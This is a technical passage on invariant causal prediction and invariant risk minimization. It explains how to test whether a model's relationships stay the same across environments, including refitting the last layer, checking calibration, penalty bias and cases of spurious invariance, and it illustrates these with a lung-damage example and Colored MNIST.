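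Wu and colleagues prove that the probability concentrates on the true set as the data grow, but their result requires that only one set be invariant. For both {X1} and {X1, X2}, the true densities are the same in A as in B. If these densities are known and the two sets have equal priors, each set keeps a probability of one half no matter how many patients there are.

The table compares the methods with unlimited data, a large γ and equal priors. Only the instrument changes between A and C, so Y has the same distribution in both and the empty set is invariant.

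| Environments | Invariant sets | ICP | Smallest-set rule | Penalised least squares | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | {X1}; {X1, X2} | X1 | X1 | X1 and X2 | half on each set |
| A and C | empty set; {X1} | nothing | nothing | X1 | half on each set |
| A, B and C | {X1} | X1 | X1 | X1 | all on {X1} |

ICP misses causes unless the environments change them. The penalised method instead needs environments that disturb the effects, and it reports false causes without them.

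Posterior probabilities do not control the rate of false causes either. Sets with a posterior probability of 95% are wrong 5% of the time only on average over systems drawn from the prior, and only if the model is right. For a particular system, the error rate can be much higher. An analyst who reports such probabilities should therefore repeat the calculation with other priors.

### The computational cost of the search

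Thirty input variables have more than a billion subsets, and ICP has to test all of them before it can report a cause. It can stop early if it accepts the empty set or two sets with no variable in common, because the result is then empty whatever the remaining tests would show.

Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the sets or screening the inputs first. In the yeast study, they reduced thousands of genes to ten candidates for each outcome and considered sets of at most three, leaving 176 to test per outcome. If screening keeps all the true causes with probability 95%, the guarantee for the whole procedure falls from 95% to 90%.

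For large problems, Wu and colleagues approximate the posterior by estimating a probability for each variable. This let them use all 6,169 genes as inputs, and they report better predictions than earlier methods on the same data. The approximation adds error beyond that from the model and the prior.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of inputs has the same non-zero slopes in two environments. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can always answer this question in time that grows no faster than a power of the number of inputs. The problem stays hard with unlimited data, even if the environments differ enough to identify the best invariant predictor. The proof translates logical puzzles into pairs of covariance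 matrices, so that finding an invariant set amounts to solving the puzzle. The result concerns the worst case, and many real problems may be much easier.

Gu and colleagues propose a faster method for these easier problems. It adds a penalty on each input to pooled least squares, and the penalty is larger when including that input makes the best predictions vary more between environments. As the penalty's weight grows, the solution moves smoothly from the pooled regression to the causal one, if the relations among the inputs are simple enough.

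By design, the method keeps some unstable inputs at intermediate weights, so its list of variables is not a list of causes and has no error rate. Keeping these inputs can improve prediction. If cows stand on grass in 95% of the photographs from one environment and 70% from another, a model that ignores the background loses accuracy in any environment where that share is above 50%.

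## Checking the invariance of a trained representation

A neural network builds its own features, so an analyst who has trained one with IRM or a related method has no list of variables to test. The analyst can instead use fresh cases from the same environments to test whether the network's last layer has the same coefficients in every environment. This gives better evidence than the training penalty, which is usually close to zero by the end of training because training reduces it on the training cases, whatever the network learns.

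### Refitting the last layer

Most networks end in a linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features from the layers before it. IRM requires that one last layer be optimal in every environment. An analyst can check this in five steps:

1. Before training, set aside some cases from every environment. Do not use them to train the network, to decide when to stop or to choose the penalty weight λ.
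2. After training, freeze the network and compute its features for these cases.
3. Fit a new last layer, including a constant, in each environment, and a shared one on all the environments together.
4. Test whether the separate layers are equal. For a numerical outcome, use a Chow or Wald test. For a yes-or-no outcome, the new layers are logistic regressions, and twice the gain in log-likelihood from fitting them separately follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. With m environments and k coefficients, it has (m − 1)k degrees of freedom.
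5. Measure how much the separate layers reduce the prediction error.

In the running example, a network might have learned to predict lung damage from exposure X1, from the reading X2 with the pooled slope of 0.778, or from the average of the two. If we freeze the output and refit a single weight on it, unlimited data give these values:

| Network's output | Weight in A | Weight in B | Weight in C, where the instrument has aged |
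|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.778 × X2 | 0.857 | 1.071 | 0.429 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |

With 100 held-out patients per environment, a test detects the difference between 0.857 and 1.071 about 79% of the time. The power is the same as for the slopes on X2, because multiplying a feature by a constant does not affect the test. Even on held-out patients, the average of X1 and X2 passes in A and B and fails only when C is added.

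A network can show only a small reduction in error in step 5 and still have a large error in another environment. Using the shared weight for the second network raises the squared error by only 6% in A and 2% in B, but the same network has an error of 2.52 in C, where predicting the average for every patient gives an error of 2.

The constant in step 3 matters because IRMv1 lacks one. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs zero for every case. No rescaling of zero improves the prediction, so the penalty is zero, even if the average outcome is 1 in one hospital and 3 in another. The refitted constants would differ between the two hospitals.

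The analyst also has to decide where to freeze the network. Suppose the last hidden layer contains both X1 and X2, but the final weights are 1 and 0, so the network predicts from X1 alone. Its output is invariant across A, B and C. But refitting on the hidden layer gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in A and 0.8 and 0.2 in C, so the test rejects invariance. The analyst should test the output if the network will be used as it stands, or the hidden layer if the last layer will be retrained for each new hospital.

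The raw distance between refitted weights is a misleading measure of invariance because it depends on how the network scales its features. If the network stores X2 at one hundredth of its size, the refitted weights on it become 50 in A and 20 in C, and the difference grows from 0.3 to 30 even though the refitted models' predictions are the same. Arjovsky and colleagues found, when designing their penalty, that as a network shrinks an unstable feature towards zero, the distance between the shared and the refitted weights grows without limit, then drops to zero when the feature vanishes. A Wald test avoids the scaling problem because the standard errors grow along with the weights.

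The test has less power when the layer is wide. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 features in its last hidden layer. Suppose the environments differ in only one coefficient, and a test of that coefficient alone would detect the difference 79% of the time. A joint test of all 512 coefficients and the constant would detect it only about 8% of the time. The analyst can instead test the output alone, or reduce the layer to a few combinations of features chosen without looking at the held-out outcomes.

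### Calibration in each environment

A refitted linear layer can miss nonlinear differences between environments. Checking calibration covers these too, at least for the network's output. A classifier is calibrated if the outcome occurs in 90% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.9, and likewise for every other probability. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose checking this separately in each environment. In their example, a classifier gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other, so the relationship between illness and the features behind the score differs between the hospitals.

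A classifier can be invariant without being perfectly calibrated. If 80% of these patients were ill in both hospitals, the classifier would be overconfident but invariant, and replacing 0.9 with 0.8 would correct it in both. With rates of 85% and 95%, no single correction would work for both hospitals. Wald and colleagues prove that, for any invariant classifier, a single correction of its scores calibrates it in all the training environments without raising the squared error in any of them. The correction replaces each score with the outcome rate at that score, which is the same in every environment. Conversely, a classifier calibrated in every environment is invariant.

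A plot of the outcome rate against the score, with one curve per environment, shows such differences. Arjovsky and colleagues drew one for Colored MNIST, a task they built from the handwritten digits. The network has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong. Each digit is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A network that uses only colour will assign a probability of about 0.85 to the label that matches the colour in both environments, which is too high in the first and too low in the second. One that uses only shape can be right 75% of the time in both. The curves for IRM were closer together than those for pooled training but still separated at extreme scores, which Arjovsky and colleagues attribute to the small number of cases there.

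For this comparison to distinguish 85% from 95% with 80% power, each hospital needs about 140 patients with scores near 0.9. If a tenth of a hospital's patients have such scores, it needs about 1,400 patients in total.

The expected calibration error, the usual summary, also depends on sample size. It is the average absolute gap between predicted and observed rates when cases are binned by score. Chance alone produces gaps, so a perfectly calibrated classifier will have an error of about 3 percentage points on average with 1,000 cases spread evenly over ten bins, and about 10 points with 100 cases. A small hospital will therefore look worse calibrated than a large one even when the model works equally well in both. A fairer comparison fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the score in each environment and tests whether the coefficients are equal.

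Accuracy also has to be checked alongside calibration, because a model that assigns every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated in any environment with that same average. The number of environments still matters. Wald and colleagues prove that, when features are normally distributed, a linear classifier calibrated in every training environment uses no unstable features if there are more than twice as many environments as unstable features and the environments are not redundant.

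Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, measured calibration in new environments for networks trained on pooled data and networks trained with IRMv1. On the coloured digits of Colored MNIST, the calibration error was 58 points after pooled training and 10 after IRMv1. On PACS and VLCS, two collections of ordinary images, IRMv1 did no better than pooled training. The errors were 12.8 and 22.1 points after pooled training, and 14.7 and 22.8 after IRMv1. So the large improvement on Colored MNIST does not reliably predict how well IRMv1 will do on other images.

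### The bias of the IRMv1 penalty

The penalty squares an estimated gradient, and squaring turns random error into a positive number. Write g for the true gradient in one environment and s² for the variance, across patients, of each patient's contribution to it. With n patients, the expected value of the squared sample gradient is

g² + s²/n.

For squared error, each patient contributes −2Φ(Y − Φ) to the gradient, where Φ is the prediction. For the causal predictor X1, the true gradient is zero and s² is 4 times the variance of exposure, which gives s² = 4 in A and 16 in B. Its expected sample penalty, summed over both environments, is therefore 20/n. The pooled predictor 0.778 × X2 has a true penalty of 0.54 and a variance term of 18/n.

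| Patients per environment | Expected penalty, X1 | Expected penalty, 0.778 × X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| 37 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.54 |

With 37 patients per environment, the perfectly invariant predictor has the same expected penalty as the non-invariant one with unlimited data. A penalty of 0.54 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sample size.

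In this example, X1 still has the lower expected penalty when both predictors use the same data. In the IRM paper's example, where the outcome is much noisier, the ranking can reverse. The causal predictor has an expected penalty of 2,000/n, and the prediction "Y equals X2" has 8 + 256/n, so the causal predictor has the higher penalty when there are fewer than 218 observations per environment. Training on small batches with this penalty would push a network towards using the effect, because the variance term is smaller for predictors with small errors.

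Arjovsky and colleagues published code that avoids the bias. It shuffles the cases in each environment, splits them in half, and computes the gradient on each half. It then multiplies the two gradients instead of squaring one. The random errors in the halves are independent, so their product averages to zero, and the expected result is g² at any sample size.

The corrected penalty is still noisy and can be negative. For X1 with 37 patients per environment, its standard error is about 0.9, too large to distinguish 0 from 0.54. Estimating s² and subtracting s²/n from the squared gradient is equivalent to averaging over all ways of halving the data, and reduces the standard error to about 0.64.

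The penalty also depends on the units of the outcome. If the analyst records lung damage in units ten times smaller, the penalty of the same predictor rises from 0.54 to about 5,400, so no fixed threshold can separate invariant from non-invariant models. The refitted weights of 0.857 and 1.071 do not change, and they contain the same information because the gradient equals twice the mean square of the predictions, multiplied by one minus the refitted weight.

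### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Splitting the data in half does not help if the network has already fitted both halves. A large network can memorise its training cases, so that every prediction Φ equals the outcome Y. Every term averaged in the gradient is a multiple of the error Y − Φ, so the gradient is then exactly zero in every environment, and refitting the last layer on the training data gives a weight of exactly 1. Both results would occur even if someone had shuffled the outcomes among the patients before training, leaving no real relationship to learn.

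Classifiers behave almost the same way. If a network classifies every training case correctly with a log-odds score of 10, each case contributes about 0.0005 to the gradient, and the penalty is about 0.0000002 per environment. Refitting a logistic regression on these cases fails because larger weights always fit better.

The penalty is small even when the fit is not quite perfect. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that the penalty, which is a squared gradient, is at most 2Lδ, where δ is the training error summed over the environments and L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the dummy predictor varies. The training error cannot fall below zero, so it cannot be steep when it is already close to zero. For squared error, L is twice the mean square of the predictions. If a network's predictions have a mean square of 2 and its training error is 0.001, its penalty is therefore at most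 0.008 in any environment, whether it relies on causes or on effects.

Yoshida and Slavakis also observed a misleading penalty in practice. Over the last 50 rounds of training on Colored MNIST, the penalty of IRMv1 was close to zero. Networks they trained with a modified penalty, which squares each case's gradient before averaging, had larger penalties but were more accurate and better calibrated in the test environment.

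The modified penalty can't be used to confirm invariance either. It equals the expected value of the ordinary penalty for a sample of one case per environment, so it includes the whole variance term. In the running example, it is 20 for X1, 18.6 for 0.778 × X2 and 12 for the average of X1 and X2. X1 has the highest penalty even though it is the only one of the three predictors that remains invariant in C.

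Held-out cases solve the problem of perfect fit because the network was not trained on their outcomes. A network that has memorised noise makes errors on these cases, and the refitted weights show whether those errors follow the same pattern in every environment.

### What happened when the training data shrank

Bae, Choi and Lee (2021) gave an early warning about the penalty in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*. They trained networks on Colored MNIST with 25,000, 12,500 and 6,250 images per environment. Their method, Meta-IRM, adjusts the network to one environment and then measures its error in the other, so that training favours changes that help in both.

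The table shows their accuracy on test images where the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, as in one of the training environments, and on images where it agrees only 10% of the time. A network that does not use colour would be equally accurate on both.

| Method | Images per environment | Accuracy, 90% agreement | Accuracy, 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 25,000 | 88.6% | 16.4% |
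| IRMv1 | 25,000 | 71.4% | 66.9% |
| IRMv1 | 12,500 | 73.2% | 58.5% |
| V-REx | 25,000 | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| V-REx | 12,500 | 75.0% | 61.3% |
| Meta-IRM | 25,000 | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| Meta-IRM | 12,500 | 70.6% | 68.3% |

Halving the data widened the gap for IRMv1 from 4.5 to 14.7 percentage points. With 6,250 images, the results for IRMv1 and V-REx came even closer to those of pooled training. The IRMv1 penalty was close to zero at all three dataset sizes, so it did not reveal that the network was relying more on colour.

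The variance term is too small to explain this. With 6,250 images per environment, it adds less than 0.0001 to the penalty for a classifier that uses only shape, while the true penalty for a classifier that uses only colour is about 0.015. Partial memorisation is a more likely reason, since a network can fit a small training set more easily, but Bae and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Later work supports this. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) cite studies in which the performance of IRM methods depended on dataset size, and others in which many of the methods did badly with large networks. In their own experiments on Colored MNIST, they found that some of the reported differences between methods came from the batch size used in training. Most researchers had computed each update from all 50,000 images at once. With this approach,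 average accuracy over several test environments ranged from 65.4% to 67.9% across seven methods. With batches of 1,000, every method improved, and the range narrowed to 67.7–68.8%.

### Scores based on reweighting

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that researchers have paid much less attention to evaluating models under changed conditions than to training them. Two related proposals are meant to fill part of this gap by measuring invariance with a single number.

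Both start from a true statement. Suppose the average outcome given the representation Φ is the same in two hospitals. If we reweight the patients of the second hospital so that their inputs are distributed as in the first, their average expected outcome must equal the first hospital's average. The weight is the density ratio ρ, which is the density of a patient's inputs in the first hospital divided by their density in the second. For environments e and e′, define

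q(e, e′) = the average over e′ of E[Y | Φ] × ρ,

where E[Y | Φ] is the conditional mean in e′. For e′ = e the weights are all 1, and q(e, e) is simply the average outcome in e. Under invariance, q(e, e′) = q(e, e) for every pair.

Tang and Liu (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Invariant Representation*, take the variance of q(e, e′) over e′ and average it over e. In one simulation with a hidden common cause, the score was 0.094 for pooled training and 0.052 for IRM. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, divide by the result for the raw inputs, so that the score doesn't depend on the units of the outcome:

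CRIC = [ sum of (q(e, e′) − q(e, e))² for Φ ] ÷ [ the same sum for the raw inputs ].

CRIC is 0 for a perfectly invariant representation and, by construction, 1 for a model trained on pooled data. On American stock data, with 37 facts about each company as inputs and the years 2014 to 2016 as environments, CRIC was 0.168 for IRMv1 and 0.021 for V-REx. On data from 2017 and 2018, it was 0.364 for IRMv1 and 0.135 for V-REx. Tang and Liu conclude that both methods learned some invariance and that V-REx suits these data better.

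These results do not support that conclusion, because the estimator never uses the outcomes. It replaces the conditional mean in each environment with the model's own prediction f, which is the same function in every environment. For any function f, the average of f × ρ over e′ equals the average of f over e, because ρ converts one distribution into the other. With correct weights and enough data, every term in the sum therefore goes to zero, whether or not the model is invariant. In a real sample, the terms reflect only sampling noise and errors in the estimated weights. The earlier score has the same defect.

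The noise grows with the size of the predictions, so models with smaller predictions get better scores. Multiplying the pooled model's predictions by 0.145 would give a CRIC of 0.021, the value for V-REx on the stock data, without making the model any more invariant. Penalties like those in IRMv1 and V-REx often shrink predictions, which could explain why both methods scored below 1.

Tang and Liu prove that the estimate of CRIC approaches its true value if the sum for the raw inputs is greater than zero. Their simulations do not meet this condition. All the variables have mean zero and are linearly related, so q is zero for every pair of environments, and the true CRIC is 0/0. Their estimates of q averaged between −0.09 and 0.64, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 1.9.

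Using the outcomes would repair the estimator. The analyst would average Y × ρ over e′, where ρ is now the density ratio of the representation rather than of the raw inputs, and compare the result with the average outcome in e. But equal averages are not sufficient for invariance, though they are necessary. For X2 in the running example, the differences between A and B average to zero, as they do in the GCM, so X2 would get a perfect repaired score even though it is not invariant. A constant representation also gets a perfect score if the average outcome is the same in every environment. Tang and Liu acknowledge that a representation that is zero for every case has a CRIC of 0, and recommend considering accuracy as well.

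Density ratios also require the environments to overlap. The weight that makes A's patients resemble B's is ½ × exp(3 × X1²/8) for a patient with exposure X1. This is 0.5 at an exposure of 0 and about 200 at an exposure of 4, which hardly any patient in A reaches. The weights have infinite variance, so a few extreme patients can dominate the average even in a large sample. The environments in Tang and Liu's simulations overlap much less. In the simulations without a hidden variable, each of the five causes has a standard deviation of 0.2 in one environment and 5 in another. Nearly all values in the first environment lie within 0.7 of zero, but only about one case in 60,000 from the second has all five causes in that range.

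## How a non-invariant predictor can pass the tests

Larger samples and fresh held-out cases solve many of the problems described so far. But some predictors pass the tests even with unlimited data and then fail in a new environment. A true causal model can also fail the tests, which an analyst may misread as evidence against the causes.

### An effect that no environment disturbs

In the running example, the average of exposure X1 and the instrument reading X2 passes every test in environments A and B with an error of 0.5, half that of the causal model. Write ε for the noise in lung damage Y and η for the instrument's error, which has variance t. Since X2 = X1 + ε + η, the average misses Y by

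Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = (ε − η)/2,

and its mean squared error is (1 + t)/4. The variance of exposure, the only thing that differs between A and B, does not appear in this formula. In environment C, where t = 4, the error is 1.25. If the instrument wears further, to t = 9, the error reaches 2.5. The causal model misses Y only by ε, so its error stays at 1.

The average is still the better predictor when t is below 3. Someone who knows that every hospital maintains its instruments well could reasonably use the average, even though its invariance is spurious.

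A small environment is enough to detect non-invariance if its instrument is badly worn. In the regression on both inputs, the weight on X2 is 1/(1 + t), which is 0.5 in A, 0.2 in C and 0.1 when t = 9. Detecting the difference between A and C with 80% power takes about 36 patients in each environment. Comparing A with an environment where t = 9 takes about 17 in each, but if t is only 1.5, the weight is 0.4 and the comparison takes about 380 in each.

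### A penalty weaker than the principle

IRMv1 only checks whether rescaling the predictions would improve them, which is less than IRM requires. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this can matter, using an example that reduces Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour. Both inputs and the label take the values +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in both training environments, while colour disagrees in 20% of cases in one and 25% in the other. Given shape alone, the average label is 0.8 × shape in both environments, so 0.8 × shape is the invariant predictor.

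Consider the prediction w₁ × shape + w₂ × colour. Let a be the average of shape × label, which is 0.8, and b the average of colour × label, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. The IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment if

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b.

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂. One possibility is w₂ = 0, which gives the invariant predictor or the constant 0. The other is w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625, which gives w₂ = ±0.331. So two predictors that use colour also have no penalty, and one of them has a lower training error than the invariant predictor. These are the mean squared errors:

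| Predictor | Colour wrong in 20% | Colour wrong in 25% | Colour wrong in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training: 0.692 × shape + 0.246 × colour | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Invariant: 0.8 × shape | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRMv1, large penalty: 0.625 × shape + 0.331 × colour | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

Kamath and colleagues report half the squared error, and their value of 0.28 for pooled training in the last environment should be 0.30. As the penalty weight grows, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the first row to the last, so the model relies more on colour.

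The IRMv1 predictor passes because its errors cancel. When shape and colour are both +1, it predicts 0.956, which is higher than the average label in either environment (0.946 in one and 0.929 in the other). When shape is +1 and colour is −1, it predicts 0.294, which is lower than the averages of 0.385 and 0.5. In both environments, these two errors exactly offset each other in the penalty. Refitting the last layer with a weight and a constant does not reveal the problem either, because the refitted weight is 1 and the constant is 0 in both environments.

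Checking calibration at each score does reveal that the predictor is not invariant. Among cases with a score of 0.294, 69% have the label +1 in one environment and 75% in the other. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 3,400 cases per environment, counting the matching cases with a score of −0.294. In the environment where colour is wrong in 90% of cases, the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1 when the predictor is most confident.

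Adding environments does not remove the extra solutions. The gradient in the penalty is linear in the share of cases in which colour is wrong, so if it is zero for two different shares, it is zero for all shares. New environments can still change which solution has the lowest error. IRMv1 with a large penalty picks the non-invariant predictor if colour is wrong in fewer than about 29% of cases on average across the environments. Adding one environment where colour is wrong in 60% of cases raises the average to 35%, and IRMv1 then picks the invariant predictor.

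The extra solutions exist only if shape disagrees with the label in fewer than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of cases. In the original Colored MNIST the share is 25%, so good results there are weak evidence about problems with cleaner labels. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured images, IRMv1 clearly beat pooled training on the original task but merely matched it when shape disagreed with the label in 10% of cases. The failure was more visible when the network processed digit and colour separately.

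A very large penalty can also produce a predictor that passes because it is useless. With three environments in which shape is wrong in 25% of cases, the exact constraint allows the invariant predictor. When Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling noise, the constraint allowed only the constant predictor 0.

### Choosing the worse of two invariant predictors

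Even the exact form of IRM can select a poor predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with two inputs, U and V, that take the values −1, 0 and 1. U takes each value with probability 1/3. V is −1 or 1 with probability 1/3 − θ each, and 0 otherwise, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. In every environment, the average label is 0.3U given U alone and 0.3V given V alone. The average label given both inputs varies with θ, so IRM has to select a predictor that uses only one of them.

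The predictor 0.3U has a mean squared error of 0.94 in every environment, while 0.3V has an error of 0.94 + 0.18θ. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses 0.3V. As θ approaches 1/3, V is almost always 0 and the error of 0.3V approaches 1, which is the error of always predicting 0.

No invariance test can flag V, because its relation to the label is the same in every environment. The analyst has to look at how the error varies between environments and ask what would happen if V rarely took informative values. Requiring equal errors would favour U here, but in the IRM paper's example with unequal noise, it favours an effect over the true cause.

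Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a more favourable result. Under a few conditions, the exact form of IRM minimises the largest error over all environments in which the outcome has the same conditional distribution given certain inputs. The training data must cover all values of these stable inputs, and the representation must have enough dimensions. The most demanding condition is that any representation that is invariant in the training environments is also invariant in all the others.

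This last condition assumes that there is no spurious invariance, which is what an analyst would want to test. The example with U and V does not contradict the theorem, because the condition fails there. If U is the stable input, the theorem's collection includes environments where the relation between V and the label changes. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody has yet found conditions on the training environments that guarantee this condition in their general setting.

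A predictor can pass the tests in infinitely many training environments and still not be invariant. In another construction by Kamath and colleagues, environments are indexed by a setting that runs from 0 to 1. Only the reliability of colour changes until the setting reaches 1/4, after which colour stays fixed and the reliability of shape changes. Training environments that all lie below 1/4 therefore wrongly suggest that shape is invariant. Kamath and colleagues also prove that almost any two environments suffice for exact IRM if the inputs and outcome take finitely many values and all probabilities are analytic functions of the setting. This condition rules out the construction above, because an analytic function's values on any small interval determine it everywhere. However, training data cannot confirm that real probabilities are analytic.

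### Changes that cancel or disappear

Two changes can offset each other. Suppose that in a new environment D, a busy season makes exposure more variable, with v = 2, and also wears the instrument slightly, with t = 1.5. The slope on X2 alone is (v + 1)/(v + 1 + t), which is 2/3 in both A and D:

| Inputs | Slopes in A | Slopes in D | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
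| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A Wald test on the slopes accepts X2 at any sample size, and the IRMv1 penalty for the predictor 0.667 × X2 is zero. This predictor's average error of 0.83 is lower than the causal model's, so among linear predictors, IRMv1 with a large penalty would select the one based on the effect, X2. In environment C, this predictor has an error of 2, the same as predicting the average for everyone.

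Comparing residual variances reveals the coincidence when each environment has about 190 patients. So does adding environment B, where exposure varies without any wear and the slope is 0.833. Adding more busy seasons might not help if exposure and wear always rise together.

A change can also alter the shape of a distribution without changing its variance. Peters and colleagues describe an intervention that multiplies a cause by a random factor whose square averages 1. For example, half of the patients might have no exposure and the other half an exposure with variance 2. The overall variance is still 1, as in A, so a test that compares only the mean and variance of Y accepts the empty set. A test of the whole distribution can detect the change, because damage beyond ±4 occurs in about 1% of patients instead of 0.5%.

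A mechanism that levels off can hide a change almost completely. Suppose a second pollutant X3 also causes damage, and Y = tanh(X1 + X3) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Tanh levels off near 1. If everyone's exposure X1 is 3, raising X3 from 0 to 1 increases average damage by only 0.004, and detecting this takes over 200,000 patients in each group. If X1 is 0, the same change raises average damage by 0.76, and about seven patients per group are enough. If the curve were completely flat, no sample would be large enough to detect the change. Patel notes that users cannot check from data whether such a cancellation has occurred. They can, however, include an environment with low exposure, where changes in other causes would be visible.

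### When the true causes fail the test

*Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference* (Christiansen and Peters, 2018) gives a simple case in which a test rejects a true cause. Damage is Y = X1 + H + noise, where X1 is exposure and H is an unmeasured cause, such as smoking. If H averages 0 in one hospital and 1 in another, average damage at the same exposure differs by 1. With enough data, the test rejects {X1}, although exposure causes damage and has the same effect in both hospitals.

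A hidden variable that also influences exposure can change the slope. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, give a formula for this. Suppose X1 is H plus its own noise with variance ω, and H has variance 1. The regression slope of Y on X1 is then

1 + 1/(1 + ω),

although the causal slope is 1. If ω is 1 in one environment and 4 in another, the regression slopes are 1.5 and 1.2.

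The pattern of a rejection gives a clue to its source. The table shows how the regression on X1 changes in four cases:

| Difference between environments | Constant | Slope | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause higher by 1 on average | rises by 1 | same | same |
| Noise in Y doubles in variance | same | same | doubles |
| Assay reads 20% too high | same | 1 to 1.2 | 1 to 1.44 |
| Hidden common cause; ω rises from 1 to 4 | same | 1.5 to 1.2 | 1.5 to 1.8 |

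Different problems can produce the same pattern, so the analyst needs further evidence. For example, if the analyst suspects the assay, the two hospitals can measure the same samples.

ICP offers some protection in these cases that a predictor trained with IRM lacks. If the test rejects every set, ICP's list is empty. If a wrong set passes, Peters and colleagues show that, under assumptions that exclude exact cancellation, there is at least a 95% probability that some passing set contains only direct or indirect causes of Y, and therefore that ICP's list contains no effects of Y. Christiansen and Peters add that the list is often empty.

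Peters and colleagues also propose a weaker hypothesis for hidden common causes. It requires only that Y − Xγ have the same distribution in every environment for some coefficients γ, and allows this remainder to be correlated with the inputs. In the example with ω, the true coefficient of 1 satisfies it, but so does "Y equals X2" in environments A and B, because the remainder is the instrument's error. ICP would therefore accept both {X1} and {X2}, which share no variable, and report no causes.

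The weaker hypothesis also assumes that the hidden variable H has the same distribution in every environment. If the average of H shifts, as in the smoking example, {X1} fails while {X2} and {X1, X2} pass, so ICP would report X2 as a cause when it is an effect. An analyst should use this version only with good reason to believe that the assumption holds.

Without limits on the hidden variable, it could also explain every rejection. Christiansen and Peters prove that any set of inputs can then be made to look invariant, since the hidden variable could record which hospital each patient attended. They therefore assume that it takes only a few values. For example, if the hidden variable is smoking, and smoking adds 2 to damage, patients in every hospital lie around the same two parallel lines, and only the share on each line differs. The user chooses the number of lines, and the test fits them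 in each environment and checks whether they agree across environments.

Borriero and colleagues distinguish a hidden common cause from a hidden intermediate step. If exposure causes unmeasured inflammation that causes damage, the relation between exposure and damage stays invariant as long as no environment acts on the inflammation, and exposure then counts as a direct cause. For hidden common causes, they use instrumental variables, which influence an input but affect the outcome only through it. In simulations with hidden common causes and 1,000 observations, this method found the right set in 92% of 50 runs, compared with 18% for their method that ignores such causes.

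The procedure compares residual variances across environments. Among the sets of variables that pass, it picks the one that fits best, allowing for the number of variables. In A and B, it would pick {X1, X2}, which has a residual variance of 0.5 in both. The procedure did well in the simulations because the interventions disturbed every observed input, including the effects.

Borriero and colleagues also analysed measurements of 11 biochemical agents in cells. Three of them, Jnk, PKC and Akt, passed the test as the causes of two others. When the researchers treated Jnk as unobserved, PKC and Akt alone failed, but they passed once the analysis allowed for a hidden common cause (p = 0.55). This is more an illustration than a confirmation, because the researchers knew which variable they had hidden, and a p-value of 0.55 means only that the test did not reject PKC and Akt.

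### Checking for spurious invariance

The analyst should first list the mechanisms that each environment is known to change, using maintenance logs, policy changes and patient differences. For A and B, this list contains only exposure. The analyst should also list the model's inputs that could be effects of the outcome. If no environment disturbs the path from the outcome to such an input, the tests cannot show whether that input is safe to use. The list of mechanisms can also reveal a cancellation. If the logs show that an instrument deteriorated but the slope on its readings did not change, something else probably offset the wear.

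The next step is to add an environment that changes a suspected mechanism. For instance, a hospital could measure 40 patients with an old instrument. If the coefficients of {X1, X2} change while those of {X1} stay the same, the invariance of {X1, X2} is spurious. If both change, the new environment may have affected the outcome itself, and the result is inconclusive. The power calculation should come first, because the test may miss a small change in the instrument.

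Separating causes from effects requires a real change in a predictor, because adding random noise to the recorded readings on a computer changes the slopes of both. Exposure is a cause of the damage, but noise added to its recorded values would still change its slope. A real change in exposure also changes the damage and leaves the slope the same.

To find out whether a method can remove spurious features at all, the analyst can plant one. Colored MNIST does this with colour. In the running example, the analyst could create a feature S equal to Y plus random noise, with a different noise variance in each environment. S is an effect of Y by construction, and its relation to Y varies by a known amount. With X1 and S as inputs, noise of variance 1 in A and 50 patients per environment, a 5% test of the weight on S gives:

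| Variance of the planted noise in B | Weight on S in A | Weight on S in B | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 91% |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.10 | over 99% |

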